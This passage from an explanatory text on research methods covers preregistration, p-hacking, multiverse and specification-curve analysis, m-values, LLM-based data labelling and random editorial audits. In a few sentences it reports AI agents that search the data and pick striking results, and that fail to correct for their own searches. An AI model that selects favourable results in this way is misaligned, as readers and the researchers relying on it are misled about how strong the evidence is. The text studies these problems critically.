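Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Researchers had registered 83 of the trials before the trials ended, and 44 of those registrations included a pre-analysis plan.

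Brodeur and colleagues looked for an excess of results just above the 5% significance threshold and estimated how much more likely significant results were to be published than non-significant ones. Registration alone made no detectable difference on either measure. Significant results were an estimated 1.65 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones among registered trials, and 1.67 times as likely among the others.

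Registered trials with a plan looked better than those without one. Of their results close to the threshold, the share on the significant side was about 10 percentage points lower, and their publication ratio was 1.38, compared with 2.09. Results around the 10% threshold showed no such difference.

When Brodeur and colleagues instead compared trials that had a plan with unregistered trials, the difference in just-significant results was no longer statistically significant. Part of the difference between registered trials with and without a plan may therefore come from the researchers who chose not to write one. Brodeur and colleagues also warn that plans might work less well if journals made them compulsory, because researchers who now write them voluntarily may already be more careful.

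A plan also works only if someone checks the article against it. About a third of the estimates in the registered articles used outcomes that the registration did not mention, and in eight articles none of the main estimates used a registered outcome. Brodeur and colleagues cite a similar finding by Franco and colleagues (2016), who compared published survey experiments with their original questionnaires. About 40% of the studies left out at least one experimental condition, and about 70% left out some of the outcomes.

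Registered reports show a much larger difference. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology articles. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

The 96% figure is hard to explain without selection. Even if every hypothesis were true, tests with 90% power would support only about 90% of them. But selection may not explain the whole 52-point gap, because researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they think are less likely to hold. Scheel and colleagues describe a reduction in publication bias or false positives as a plausible factor.

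### When a plan is worth requiring

A plan takes time to write and can commit a researcher to an analysis that later looks poor. Kasy and Spiess (2022), in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, use a mathematical model to study when readers should still require one. In their model, an analyst wants a favourable decision, such as publication or the approval of a drug. The analyst can leave out results but can't falsify them. The reader does not know which results exist, so the analyst can always claim that a missing one was never available.

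Their main example has two experimental sites, each of which gives an independent estimate of the same effect if its experiment succeeds. The first experiment succeeds with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5, and only the analyst knows which succeeded. The table applies four possible rules to this example, using one-sided 5% tests. The last column assumes a true effect of two standard errors.

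| Reader's rule | False-positive rate | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Take the reported results at face value | 7.5% | 73% |
| Accept the claim only if both sites appear and pass a joint test | 2.3% | 40% |
| Look only at the first site | 4.5% | 57% |
| Have the analyst name the available sites before seeing results, then test all of them | 4.8% | 72% |

The first rule lets the analyst drop a bad site, and with ten sites it would produce a false positive nearly half the time. The second and third rules are safe but miss many real effects, because the reader has to guess which data exist. The fourth uses the analyst's knowledge without letting the analyst select, and it detects nearly as many real effects as the first.

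Kasy and Spiess show that the best rule has this form more generally. The analyst registers a valid test, and the reader applies it, assuming the worst about any result the analyst leaves out. A plan is therefore most useful when the analyst and the reader want different things and the analyst knows something the reader can't verify. If the reader knew which results existed, they could insist on seeing them all.

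In this model, people who analyse data only for their own use don't need a plan, because they have no reason to deceive themselves. That is reasonable for a perfectly rational analyst, but it fits less well with the sincere p-hackers Simmons and colleagues described, who might benefit from a plan even if nobody else read their work.

### Registering after the search

Kasy and Spiess's model assumes that the analyst commits before seeing the data. For a new trial, a reader can partly check this by comparing the registration date with the trial dates. This check doesn't work for a survey that has been public for years, because the analyst could have downloaded the data before registering.

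A researcher could have an AI agent run 1,000 specifications in the evening, register the best one the next morning and then rerun it with the same data and code, which would give the same p-value. The registration would show only that the plan came before the paper. In the earlier example, with no real effect and a correlation of 0.8 between specifications, this procedure would produce a significant positive result about 29% of the time.

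An honest researcher has trouble proving that they posted a plan before doing any analysis. Brodeur and colleagues registered a plan for their own study after collecting the test statistics but before coding which trials were registered. They still asked readers to treat the study as exploratory, because they could not prove that they hadn't started the analysis earlier.

A registered report on existing data has the same weakness. The journal's promise to publish removes most of the reward for finding a significant result, but someone who wants a particular answer, perhaps for a client, can still search the data for it before submitting the plan.

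AI also makes it practical to register many studies and publish only the successes. If an agent writes 100 sound plans to test 100 false hypotheses on independent datasets, an average of five will give a significant result at the 0.05 threshold. Each of those five papers will follow its plan exactly and report a correctly calculated p-value, so a reader who sees only one of them would find nothing wrong.

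Registries have some protection against this. AsPredicted, a popular registration site, blocks near-duplicate entries, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after an embargo, so a suspicious reader can look for the missing studies. But blocking near-duplicates doesn't stop someone from registering 100 different hypotheses, and public registrations help only if someone checks them. Registered reports are a stronger defence here because human reviewers must approve each plan and the journal then publishes the failures as well.

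### Choosing the model that labels the data

A preregistration can specify every regression and still leave a large choice open if a language model produces the data. Social scientists increasingly use such models to label text, for example to mark which sentences in a party manifesto are economically right-wing, and then compare the labels between groups.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much the choice of model and prompt affects the conclusions. They had 18 models label the texts in 37 labelling tasks from published research, using five to seven prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from the original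 labels, most of which came from people.

Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, a figure that gives equal weight to two kinds of error. With GPT-4o, 26% of the comparisons that were not significant under the original labels became significant, and 36% of those that were significant either lost significance or reversed direction.

Someone who could pick among all the combinations of model and prompt had far more room:

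- They could produce a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference under the original labels.
- They could hide 98.1% of the differences that were significant under the original labels.
- They could reverse the direction of 68.3% of those differences.

These figures include some very small models that a reviewer might question. With only the seven best models, an analyst could still produce a false difference for about 70% of hypotheses and hide a real one for about 68%. The results partly reflect a strict definition of error, because a p-value of 0.06 with the original labels and 0.04 with the model's labels counts as a wrong conclusion. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, but they also occurred far from it. The models are two or more generations old, so current ones may make fewer mistakes.

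Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models, prompts and settings, then report results from every registered combination. They also found that 100 human labels, used alone, kept the false-positive rate to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a correction. But a study with so few labels will miss many real differences.

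Registering a prompt does not help if the researcher has already tried it. A released model is always available, so anyone can test hundreds of prompts on the actual texts before registering one.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way around this. Their method restores the condition that makes registration work in a new trial, which is that the data don't exist yet:

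1. The researcher develops the prompt, settings and analysis on current models, with as much tuning as they like.
2. They register all of these, along with the statistical test, the treatment of invalid answers and a precise rule for which future models are eligible. The rule might name model families and set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score.
3. They wait until a company releases an eligible model.
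4. They run the registered analysis on the first such model and report the result.

This should work if a prompt that pushes one model towards the desired answer often fails to push another. Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. The reviews predate public chatbots, so they treated them all as human-written, and counted a prompt and its settings as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% as AI-generated. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, as if the person had started a diet in between. The second day was no lower in calories on average, so a hack succeeded if the model picked it as the lower-calorie day at least 53% of the time.

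Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. In the review task, 17 of 23 successful hacks (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73%) in the diet task. They also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

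The two success rates are similar but seem to have different causes. In the diet task, a hack that worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, but 24% of all valid runs in the results table crossed the threshold, so most of these hacks appear to have worked by luck. Thomas and colleagues intentionally set the threshold low. A coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in about 31% of cases, and a one-sided 5% test would require 59 heads. Only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, and neither did so on the next model.

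In the review task, hacks carried over 26% of the time, compared with 12% for all valid runs. Some prompts apparently bias several models in the same direction, so switching to a new model does not remove an error that both models share.

Thomas and colleagues also considered a researcher who chose configurations more strategically. At least 60% of hacks were still blocked when the researcher chose the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. Restricting the eligible models to one company left at least 50% blocked, though some of these groups were very small. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create a real effect, with the second day lower more often, the next model confirmed it about as often as a second run of the same model did.

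The median wait was only about ten days for a researcher who registered on a random date in the study period. Waiting without registering is not enough, because a researcher could still hack four of the six models released after 25 March with at least one of the 11 configurations.

Someone could also privately register many configurations and report only the one that carries over. If each has a 27% chance of carrying over and the outcomes are independent, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of ten will. Thomas and colleagues reply that all preregistration has this problem and that registries already try to limit it.

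More basically, the protocol applies only when the model's output is the data. It doesn't help with an ordinary regression on an existing survey, because registered code gives the same answer whichever model runs it. A researcher could instead register a request and let the next AI agent choose the specification. That would prevent the researcher from tuning the request to the agent, but the agent could still look at the data and pick a striking result, as the agents tested by Gunsilius and colleagues did.

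### Experiments on AI agents

Some researchers run psychology or economics experiments with AI agents as participants. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that these researchers have a great many reasonable choices and can try them at very little cost. Her example is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. She tested it with nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a typical answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which combine into 2,430 specifications.

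On her scale, 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies out of a much larger set and reported that all three show human-like anchoring, which would sound like a robustness check.

Vaccaro proposes a template that asks researchers to register:

- the exact model version, and the date of access if the company can change the model
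- the full text of every prompt
- settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and limits on length and retries
- the treatment of refusals and unreadable answers
- the prompt and version of any model that scores the responses
- every model and prompt they will use to check robustness, with a commitment to report them all

The template also allows decisions that depend on early results, if the researcher states the rule beforehand. For example, the researcher might write that they will switch to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

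Horton and colleagues (2023), whom Vaccaro quotes, doubted that preregistration has much point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it more necessary, because expense no longer discourages researchers from searching for a result they like. That is a good argument for some restraint, but preregistration restrains only what researchers do after they register, so they can still try many versions of an experiment first and register the one that worked best.

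Vaccaro would address that problem by requiring researchers to report the history of their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. A reader who learns that the registered prompt was the best of 15 can discount the result accordingly. She accepts that dishonest researchers can lie about this, but thinks a written record makes lying riskier.

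New data helps more in these experiments than with a fixed survey, because the researcher can collect more responses after registering. If the chosen prompt produced the effect by chance, the effect should disappear in the new data. But if the prompt's wording pushes that model towards the expected answer, the effect will come back every time, and the researcher may mistake it for a general fact about AI agents. The researcher can only find out whether it is general by testing other models and prompts.

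### Exploration under a label

Researchers often object that plans discourage discovery, since no one can foresee everything that will happen in a study and some of the best findings are surprises. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) shows how much work it can take to plan for everything. One research project registered ten additional plans, totaling 368 pages, just to study new outcomes in follow-up papers.

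The usual reply, which Vaccaro also gives, is that a plan doesn't forbid exploration. Researchers can run any further analysis as long as they label it exploratory and keep it separate from the planned tests. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* describes a similar practice, in which the researcher reports the planned estimate and adds a second one if the data show that another method would be better.

A reader who sees both the preregistered and the exploratory estimate can tell what the researcher changed. But the reader can't judge from the label "exploratory" how much to discount a result, because that depends on how many analyses the researcher tried. When each analysis took a day, readers could at least assume that the number was small.

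Readers may also pay little attention to the label. In Enke's experiment, people neglected the hidden numbers less after a reminder about them, but some neglect remained. A headline or policy brief may omit the label.

Vaccaro recommends following a surprising result with a second, registered study. That works well for experiments on AI agents, where new data costs very little, and for many laboratory experiments. It is much harder for a question about the effect of one law or one recession. An economist who finds an unexpected effect in data from New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase can't collect a second sample of the same event. The only untouched data will be whatever someone set aside before the search began.

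## Reporting the full distribution of results

For data that already exist, an alternative to preregistration is to run every specification that seems defensible and report all the results, so that there is no single result to select. Steegen and colleagues introduced this approach, multiverse analysis, in 2016. In 2020, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published a related method, the specification curve, which plots all the estimates in order of size and tests them together. Both methods still require someone to decide which specifications are defensible, and that decision can greatly change the distribution of results.

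### A multiverse with three choices

Imagine a trial in which a school offers tutoring to a random half of 200 pupils and wants to know whether it raises test scores. The analyst first lists the choices and the options for each:

- **Outcome.** This year's score, or the improvement since last year.
- **Controls.** None, or last year's score.
- **Sample.** All pupils; all except those with extremely high or low scores last year; or all except tutored pupils who missed most of their sessions.

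These options give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 specifications, some of which the analyst should remove. Simonsohn and colleagues say each specification should be theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, and *When AI Analysts Disagree* uses the same three conditions.

The third sample is not valid, because pupils who keep attending are probably more motivated than those who drop out, and the comparison group contains both kinds. Removing this sample leaves eight combinations, two of which are redundant. Improvement is this year's score minus last year's, so if a regression already adjusts for last year's score, using improvement as the outcome instead of this year's score gives exactly the same estimated effect of tutoring.

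The analyst runs the remaining six specifications and sorts the results by size. The numbers here are invented.

| Estimated effect (points) | p-value | Outcome | Adjusts for last year's score | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.20 | This year's score | No | All |
| 2.1 | 0.12 | This year's score | No | Without extremes |
| 2.4 | 0.02 | This year's score | Yes | All |
| 2.5 | 0.02 | This year's score | Yes | Without extremes |
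| 2.6 | 0.02 | Improvement | No | All |
| 2.7 | 0.02 | Improvement | No | Without extremes |

A specification curve graphs the same information. The upper part plots the estimates from lowest to highest with their confidence intervals, and marks underneath show which options produced each estimate. In this example, tutoring appears to help in all six specifications, but the effect is significant only in those that use last year's score in some way. Leaving out the extreme pupils makes little difference.

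### Testing the whole curve

Four of the six results are significant, but they all come from the same pupils, so they are not independent evidence. To find out how unusual the whole curve is, the analyst can shuffle the labels that show who was offered tutoring, rerun all six specifications, and repeat this, say, 1,000 times. Shuffling removes any effect of tutoring but keeps the relationship between the two years' scores. If 22 of the shuffled datasets give a median estimate at least as far from zero as the real median of 2.45, the p-value for the whole curve is about 0.02.

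Simply counting significant results would be misleading because the specifications are correlated. In the earlier example of 1,000 specifications with a correlation of 0.8, no real effect and a one-sided 2.5% test, on average 2.5% of the specifications give a significant positive result. If the specifications were independent, this share would exceed 3.3% in only one dataset in 20. With the correlation, it exceeds about 14% equally often, because an unusual sample pushes most of the estimates in the same direction.

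A permutation test of a specification curve is harder to justify when the treatment wasn't randomly assigned, because shuffling the treatment also breaks its links with the control variables. A significant result only makes chance an unlikely explanation for the curve. The estimates can still all be wrong if every specification omits the same important variable.

### Ten papers assessed by AI agents

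Building a multiverse by hand takes a lot of work, and two studies from November 2026 had AI agents do it. The first, *When AI Analysts Disagree*, began with a pilot to test whether AI analysts would agree on a single best analysis. In the pilot, 150 agents running two Claude models tested six hypotheses about trading in a large stock fund, for a total of $1,558.

The agents disagreed widely, often because of a single choice. Those that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found that it fell by 4.6%. But all 150 agents measured change by fitting a trend line, whereas 58% of human teams in an earlier project had used relative changes.

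Comments from AI reviewers hardly reduced disagreement among the agents. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply among those using similar measures, but mostly because the agents imitated the reports. Afterward, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

Because many agents mostly rediscovered the same choices, the main study had a single agent list the choices directly for each of ten published management papers. A second agent rated every option as valid, questionable or invalid and picked the method for calculating p-values before anyone had estimated an alternative specification. Other agents wrote and checked the code. They found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and fixed them before reporting anything.

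The final grids contained 1,755 specifications. A published conclusion "survived" in a specification if the estimate had the published sign and a p-value below 0.05. The table shows six of the ten papers.

| Paper | Same sign | Survived | Choice that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | How to define the outcome |
| C | 95% | 3% | How to calculate standard errors |
| E | 22% | 0% | Whether units already treated can serve as controls |
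| F (main result) | 100% | 67% | The mathematical form of the treatment variable |
| H | 77% | 0% | Which significance test to use |
| J | 93% | 47% | Whether to compare different units or the same unit over time |

The direction of an effect was usually much more robust than its significance. The treatment in Paper C applied to whole areas, but the paper calculated standard errors at a finer level. Recalculating them for whole areas raised the p-value of the paper's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.15, although the typical estimate across the grid was slightly larger than the published one.

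The assessments also tested the papers' claims about robustness. In five of the ten papers, the data did not support an explicit claim that the results were robust. One paper stated that calculating standard errors at the level of assignment did not change the results, but every headline specification lost significance when the agents did this.

Paper A shows how a multiverse can strengthen a finding. It studied a policy that took effect on a single date, and all 216 specifications gave a positive estimate, though the typical effect was about half the published size. To test the estimates as a group, the agents repeated the analysis as if the policy had started on each of 172 other dates, which gave a p-value of 0.035 for the median estimate. This test also depended on an analytic choice, because an earlier version with comparison dates closer to the real one had given 0.09. Another AI model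 rejected the method altogether.

The researchers drew only five of these ten papers at random. They picked three others while building the system and two because of their subject. The results therefore show what such an assessment can find, but not how often published conclusions are fragile.

### 324 papers in finance

In a second, much larger study, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) examined 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments. A natural experiment is an outside event, such as a change in trading rules for some companies, that researchers treat much like a real experiment.

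The agents first tried to reproduce each paper's main result, usually by rebuilding the data from commercial and public databases. They then listed the analytic choices. A typical paper had 26 choices with 215 options in total, and a typical grid varied six of those choices, producing 192 specifications. One agent fixed the grid and the method of inference before any agent estimated an alternative. The agents that built the data could not regress outcomes on the treatment, and none could read published critiques of the paper. These rules stopped the agents from choosing a grid for its results.

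Gao and Xiao calculated a claim's "share supported" as

*S* = (specifications with the published sign and p < 0.10) / (all specifications that address the claim).

The p-values are two-sided, so this amounts to a one-sided 5% test. For 304 claims of a positive or negative effect, the share averaged 25%, had a median of 15%, and was zero for 23% of the claims. Across all specifications for these claims, 32% had the opposite sign, 43% had the published sign but were not significant, and 25% supported the claim.

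This does not mean that three-quarters of the claims are false. The agents reproduced only 42% of the original results, and they often failed because their rebuilt sample differed from the authors'. The average share supported was 41% for reproduced claims and 14% for the rest. A real effect can also lose significance when an option adds noise or leaves fewer observations. For the 16 papers that had reported no effect, the average share was 7%, close to the 5% that valid tests would give if there were no effect.

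Support for reproduced claims fell as the analysis moved away from the authors' choices. Under the grid's method of inference, the authors' own specification supported the claim 81% of the time, compared with 64% for specifications with one choice changed and 47% for those with three or more. This pattern would appear if authors picked favourable specifications, or if they knew their data and chose well. The comparison also exaggerates the drop, because a claim counted as reproduced only if the authors' specification had a p-value of 0.10 or less in the rebuilt data, a condition other specifications did not have to meet.

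For 50 of 306 claims, a single choice was decisive, meaning that the claim held in at least half the specifications under one option and in at most a tenth under another. Identifying that choice may be more useful to a reader than the overall share of specifications supporting the claim, because it shows which assumption needs defending.

### The m-value

A specification curve shows the range of possible results, and a reader may want to know where a published result falls in it. To measure this, Miao and colleagues proposed the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the one reported.

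Let *D* be the dataset, *A* a complete specification, and *T*(*D*, *A*) the result it gives, such as an estimate divided by its standard error. Let Π be a probability distribution over plausible specifications, so that each has some chance of being an analyst's choice. For a reported result *t*₀, the two-sided m-value is

*m*(*t*₀; Π) = 2 × min{Pr(*T*(*D*, *A*) ≤ *t*₀), Pr(*T*(*D*, *A*) ≥ *t*₀)}, with *A* drawn from Π.

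If 2% of plausible analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.04. Unlike a p-value, which is based on hypothetical datasets analyzed the same way, an m-value is based on different analyses of the same data.

If the reported analysis is a random draw from Π, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Let *G*(*t*) be the probability of a result no higher than *t*. If *T* varies continuously, *G*(*T*) is uniform between 0 and 1. The smaller of *G*(*T*) and 1 − *G*(*T*) is then uniform between 0 and ½, and doubling it gives a uniform m-value. So if nobody favours extreme results, about 5% of reports should have an m-value below 0.05.

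Nobody knows the true Π, so Miao and colleagues estimate it with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes descriptions of analysts with opposing views and one with no stated view.
2. Several agents work from each description, and the system logs every specification they fit, including the ones they don't choose.
3. Reviewing agents remove specifications with serious errors.
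4. The m-value is twice the share of the remaining results that are at least as far out as the reported one, on whichever side that share is smaller.

For the immigration question, 60 agents fitted about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed review. This cost about $100. The middle 95% of the scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support either a strong negative effect or a significant positive one. In effect sizes, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis.

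Miao and colleagues then placed 897 estimates from 42 human teams in this distribution. Of these, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the distribution, and 1.8% in the most extreme 1%. Among the significant human estimates, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant estimates. Miao and colleagues regard this as consistent with substantial selective reporting.

The calculation shows that the human estimates are not typical of the agents' distribution, but it can't show why. The mismatch could also arise because people and agents analyse data differently. About a fifth of the human estimates came from types of model that no agent had used. The teams reported about 21 estimates each, so most of the estimates were not a team's single favourite result. The agents may also have had slightly different data, since Gunsilius and colleagues later found errors in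 the file that Miao and colleagues shared.

The m-value can also fail to detect selection when the range of plausible results is wide. An analyst could then search for a score of −5, which corresponds to a p-value below one in a million, and still get an m-value above 0.05. And a low m-value does not mean that an analysis is wrong, because if most analysts make the same mistake, the few who avoid it will have extreme results.

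### Who decides what is defensible

Del Giudice and Gangestad warned in 2021 that most multiverse analyses do not justify the alternatives they include. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, repeat their warning that an uncurated multiverse can become an analytic "black hole". Suppose an analysis has six choices, each with one sound option and one that introduces bias. Only one of the 64 combinations is free of bias, and it could fall anywhere on the curve. The spread of the other 63 mostly shows how much different mistakes change the result. The curve describes real uncertainty only if the options behind it are about equally reasonable and answer the same question.

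Both AI multiverse studies try to handle this by having an agent reject invalid options, including the original authors' own. For the finance papers, Gao and Xiao checked how much these exclusions mattered by restoring the original authors' options to the grid. In the 251 claims they could compare, average support rose only from 23% to 26%, so overly strict exclusions do not explain most of the low support.

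For an individual paper, however, the agent's judgement can decide the result. *When AI Analysts Disagree* repeated all ten assessments with a model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models gave the same rating to 66% of the options that both had listed, and reached the same overall verdict on six papers. In three of the other four, they disagreed about the right method of inference. Support for Paper H rose from zero to 38% because GPT-5.6 Sol preferred a different significance test. Support for Paper I rose from 10% to 46% because GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed a control that the original grid had included in every specification.

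Someone who wants a particular result can also shape the list of options, even if each option on it is reasonable. In Paper A, the conclusion held in 58% of specifications with the published definition of the outcome and in 2% with the alternative, or 30% overall. An author could add three minor variations on the published definition. If the conclusion held as often with each of them as with the original, the overall figure would rise to 47%. Leaving out the alternative would raise it to 58%.

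Fixing the list of analyses in advance helps, but an experienced analyst may already know which options favour which result. Miao and colleagues trained a program to predict from the analytic choices alone whether a specification would give a positive or a negative estimate. Given one specification of each kind, it correctly identified the positive one 92% of the time. The program had trained on thousands of results from the same data, but someone who knows the literature may be able to make similar guesses. An author can favour a result more reliably than by guessing if they first compare many possible grids, then present one of them as the full multiverse.

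Even a list made in good faith will leave out choices that matter. Balaji and colleagues had language models read the code of 204 AI analyses and 19 human analyses of the football data and infer the choices each one made. They found 317 points where the analyses diverged. Bertran and colleagues had earlier sorted the AI agents' decisions into a fixed list of 21 categories, but a third of 1,120 decisions fit none of them. A shorter curated list also omitted about 60% of the most common decision points that Balaji and colleagues found.

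The written reports alone would not have revealed all these choices, because the AI reports mentioned about 64% of the decisions in the code and the human reports about 53%. The figure of 317 is uncertain, since repeated runs of the last step on identical input gave between about 281 and 317. But every decision point that appeared in more than ten analyses appeared again when Balaji and colleagues rebuilt the whole list from scratch.

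Only 17 of the 317 points were both common and seriously contested, but two options for each would still give 131,072 combinations. For a typical finance paper, 26 choices with about eight options each would give around 3 × 10²³ combinations. Any practical grid therefore covers only a small part of the possible analyses. Balaji and colleagues designed their software to show which choices affect the results most, but not the direction in which each option moves them, which makes it harder to use the software to find a favourable analysis.

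The m-value has the same difficulty, since it depends on which agents supply the comparison. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the distribution with GPT-5.4, the human estimates ranked in nearly the same order, and the two versions agreed 93% of the time on whether an estimate fell in the extreme 5%. Because few estimates are extreme, overall agreement can be this high even if the versions often disagree about which ones are. If each version flagged 13.5% of the estimates, about a quarter of those flagged by one would not be flagged by the other. The m-value also depends on the agents' instructions. Miao and colleagues told the agents to vary seven kinds of choice systematically, which may produce a wider spread of estimates than analysts would on their own. Newer models that ignore assigned beliefs might produce a narrower spread.

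### Why the share of agreeing specifications is not a probability

A claim that holds in 80% of specifications does not necessarily have an 80% chance of being true. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, explains that the specifications are not random draws from a population of possible truths. AI agents readily make the mistake of treating this percentage as a probability. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Hullman describes asking Claude Code to reproduce one of her own papers and add a multiverse analysis, with little further guidance. It did the work quickly, then summarised the multiverse by how often the results were significant.

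The share of significant results can change even when the evidence doesn't, because it depends on how finely the analyst divides the options. In the tutoring example, four of six specifications were significant, or 67%. Keeping the two redundant specifications would have made it six of eight, or 75%. Adding two more nonsignificant versions without last year's score would instead have made it four of eight, or 50%.

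The share also doesn't account for how plausible the claim was to begin with, so it isn't the probability that the effect is real. Suppose a quarter of the 1,000 specifications with a correlation of 0.8 give a significant positive result. If a single test of a real effect would have 80% power, this outcome is about 2.5 times as likely with a real effect as with none. By Bayes' theorem, a reader who thought the effect had a 10% chance of being real should now think 22%, and one who started at 50% should think 71%.

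That calculation assumes the specifications are unbiased, which they may not be. Paper J's conclusion held in 91 of 192 specifications, a fairly high share for this group of papers. But 90 of those 91 also showed an apparent effect before the treatment happened, so they probably reflected an existing difference between the groups. Adding more specifications of the same kind would have raised the share without making the conclusion more credible.

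### Robustness and preregistration as filters

Hullman is mainly concerned with AI systems that would score or reject papers automatically. She accepts simple integrity checks, such as finding fake citations or confirming that the code reproduces the reported numbers. She objects to treating robustness, replication or preregistration as general measures of scientific quality, and found 23 recent papers that link such signals to quality.

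Hullman also objects that once a robustness filter decides which papers get attention, authors will work to raise their scores and may neglect things that are harder to score, such as better theory or measurement. A filter could reject promising work whose early results are uneven, and she suggests that it might have discouraged early research on language models.

On preregistration, Hullman argues that a test can be valid even if the analyst used the same data to choose the analysis, as long as the calculation accounts for how they chose it. A strict requirement to preregister would also favour questions that are easy to specify in advance over exploratory work. And a registration does little if nobody reads it. Hullman cites a study of 201 articles in which only 14% had a review that mentioned looking at the registration.

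She doubts that human oversight solves these problems, because busy reviewers tend to rely on whatever a system flags. She proposes instead that developers state exactly what a signal measures, which decision it should inform, what assumptions connect the two and how it could fail.

A defender of these filters could reply that journals already filter papers using results that the authors chose to show, and those results become less informative as analyses become easier to run. If an outsider builds the grid, the author can't raise a paper's share by running more analyses. The share also seems somewhat informative, because in the finance study it was much higher for claims that the agents could reproduce than for those they couldn't. Hullman is right that a calculation can account for data-dependent choices, but the agents described earlier tried to correct for their own searches and failed.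 Preregistration fixes the plan in advance, so there are no such choices to account for.

This is a good reason to give editors the information, but a weaker reason to set a fixed cutoff. Requiring support in half of all specifications would reject about four-fifths of the finance claims, probably including some real effects that are hard to detect. A 40% cutoff would accept Paper J, which failed a basic check. An editor who read the full assessment would be able to see that failure, and could ask authors to defend the choice on which a fragile but promising paper depends.

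### Questions without data

The same idea can apply to questions that have no dataset. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model makes hidden decisions when it answers a question such as "Should we fear death?" It might treat the question as one about what death takes away or about how it feels to know one will die, and these readings can lead to different answers.

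Their system presents such decisions as questions with several options. A user picks an option at each decision until they reach an answer, and can then go back and try another route. The average philosophy question had 60 decisions and 140 possible answers. A language model checks the structure in six ways, for example by looking for missing options and for steps that assume more than the user agreed to.

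Ye and colleagues built versions for philosophy, poetry and deciding how an AI assistant should respond to difficult requests. In a study with 15 participants, people said the system helped them see the decisions behind an answer and explore alternatives. These versions have no equivalent of shuffling the data to test the whole set of answers, and the list of options again depends on someone's judgement. The researchers adjusted each version with the help of a single expert, and another philosopher or poet might have wanted different options. The automatic checks matched the expert's verdicts on new test cases 91% of the time.

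## Random audits, held-back data and replaying the agent

Preregistration depends on a good plan, and multiverse analysis depends on a good list of specifications. Other safeguards let an analyst or an AI agent search freely but don't let them control the final test. An editor can choose the test, a data owner can hold back some of the data, or a researcher can measure how an agent selects its results and adjust the p-value for that selection.

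### Random audits by an editor

An author who can run enough tests will eventually find five that pass, whether or not the claim is true. Sekeres suggests that the editor should pick the tests instead. The journal would fix a set of reasonable tests before anyone knows the results. After the author submits the paper, the editor would draw a few of these tests at random and ask the author or a referee to run them.

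As before, suppose a test passes with probability *a* = 0.05 if the claim is false and *b* = 0.6 if it is true, and the editor initially gives the claim a probability of π = 0.3. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the claim is true after one passed audit is

π*b* / (π*b* + (1 − π)*a*) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.035) = 0.84.

If the tests are independent, the probability after *r* passes in *r* audits is

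π*b*^*r* / (π*b*^*r* + (1 − π)*a*^*r*),

which is 98% for two passes and 99.9% for three. The number of tests the author ran does not appear in the formula, because it has no effect on which tests the editor draws. Five passes that an author picked from 1,000 tests tell the editor almost nothing, while a single random pass raises the probability from 30% to 84%.

The editor should not require a claim to pass every audit, because a true claim passes three out of three only 22% of the time. A claim can fail a few audits and still have a high final probability of being true. The table shows the smallest number of passes that leaves the editor at least 95% sure that the claim is true.

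| Tests audited | Passes needed | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 65% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 4 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 7 | 99% | 0.003% |

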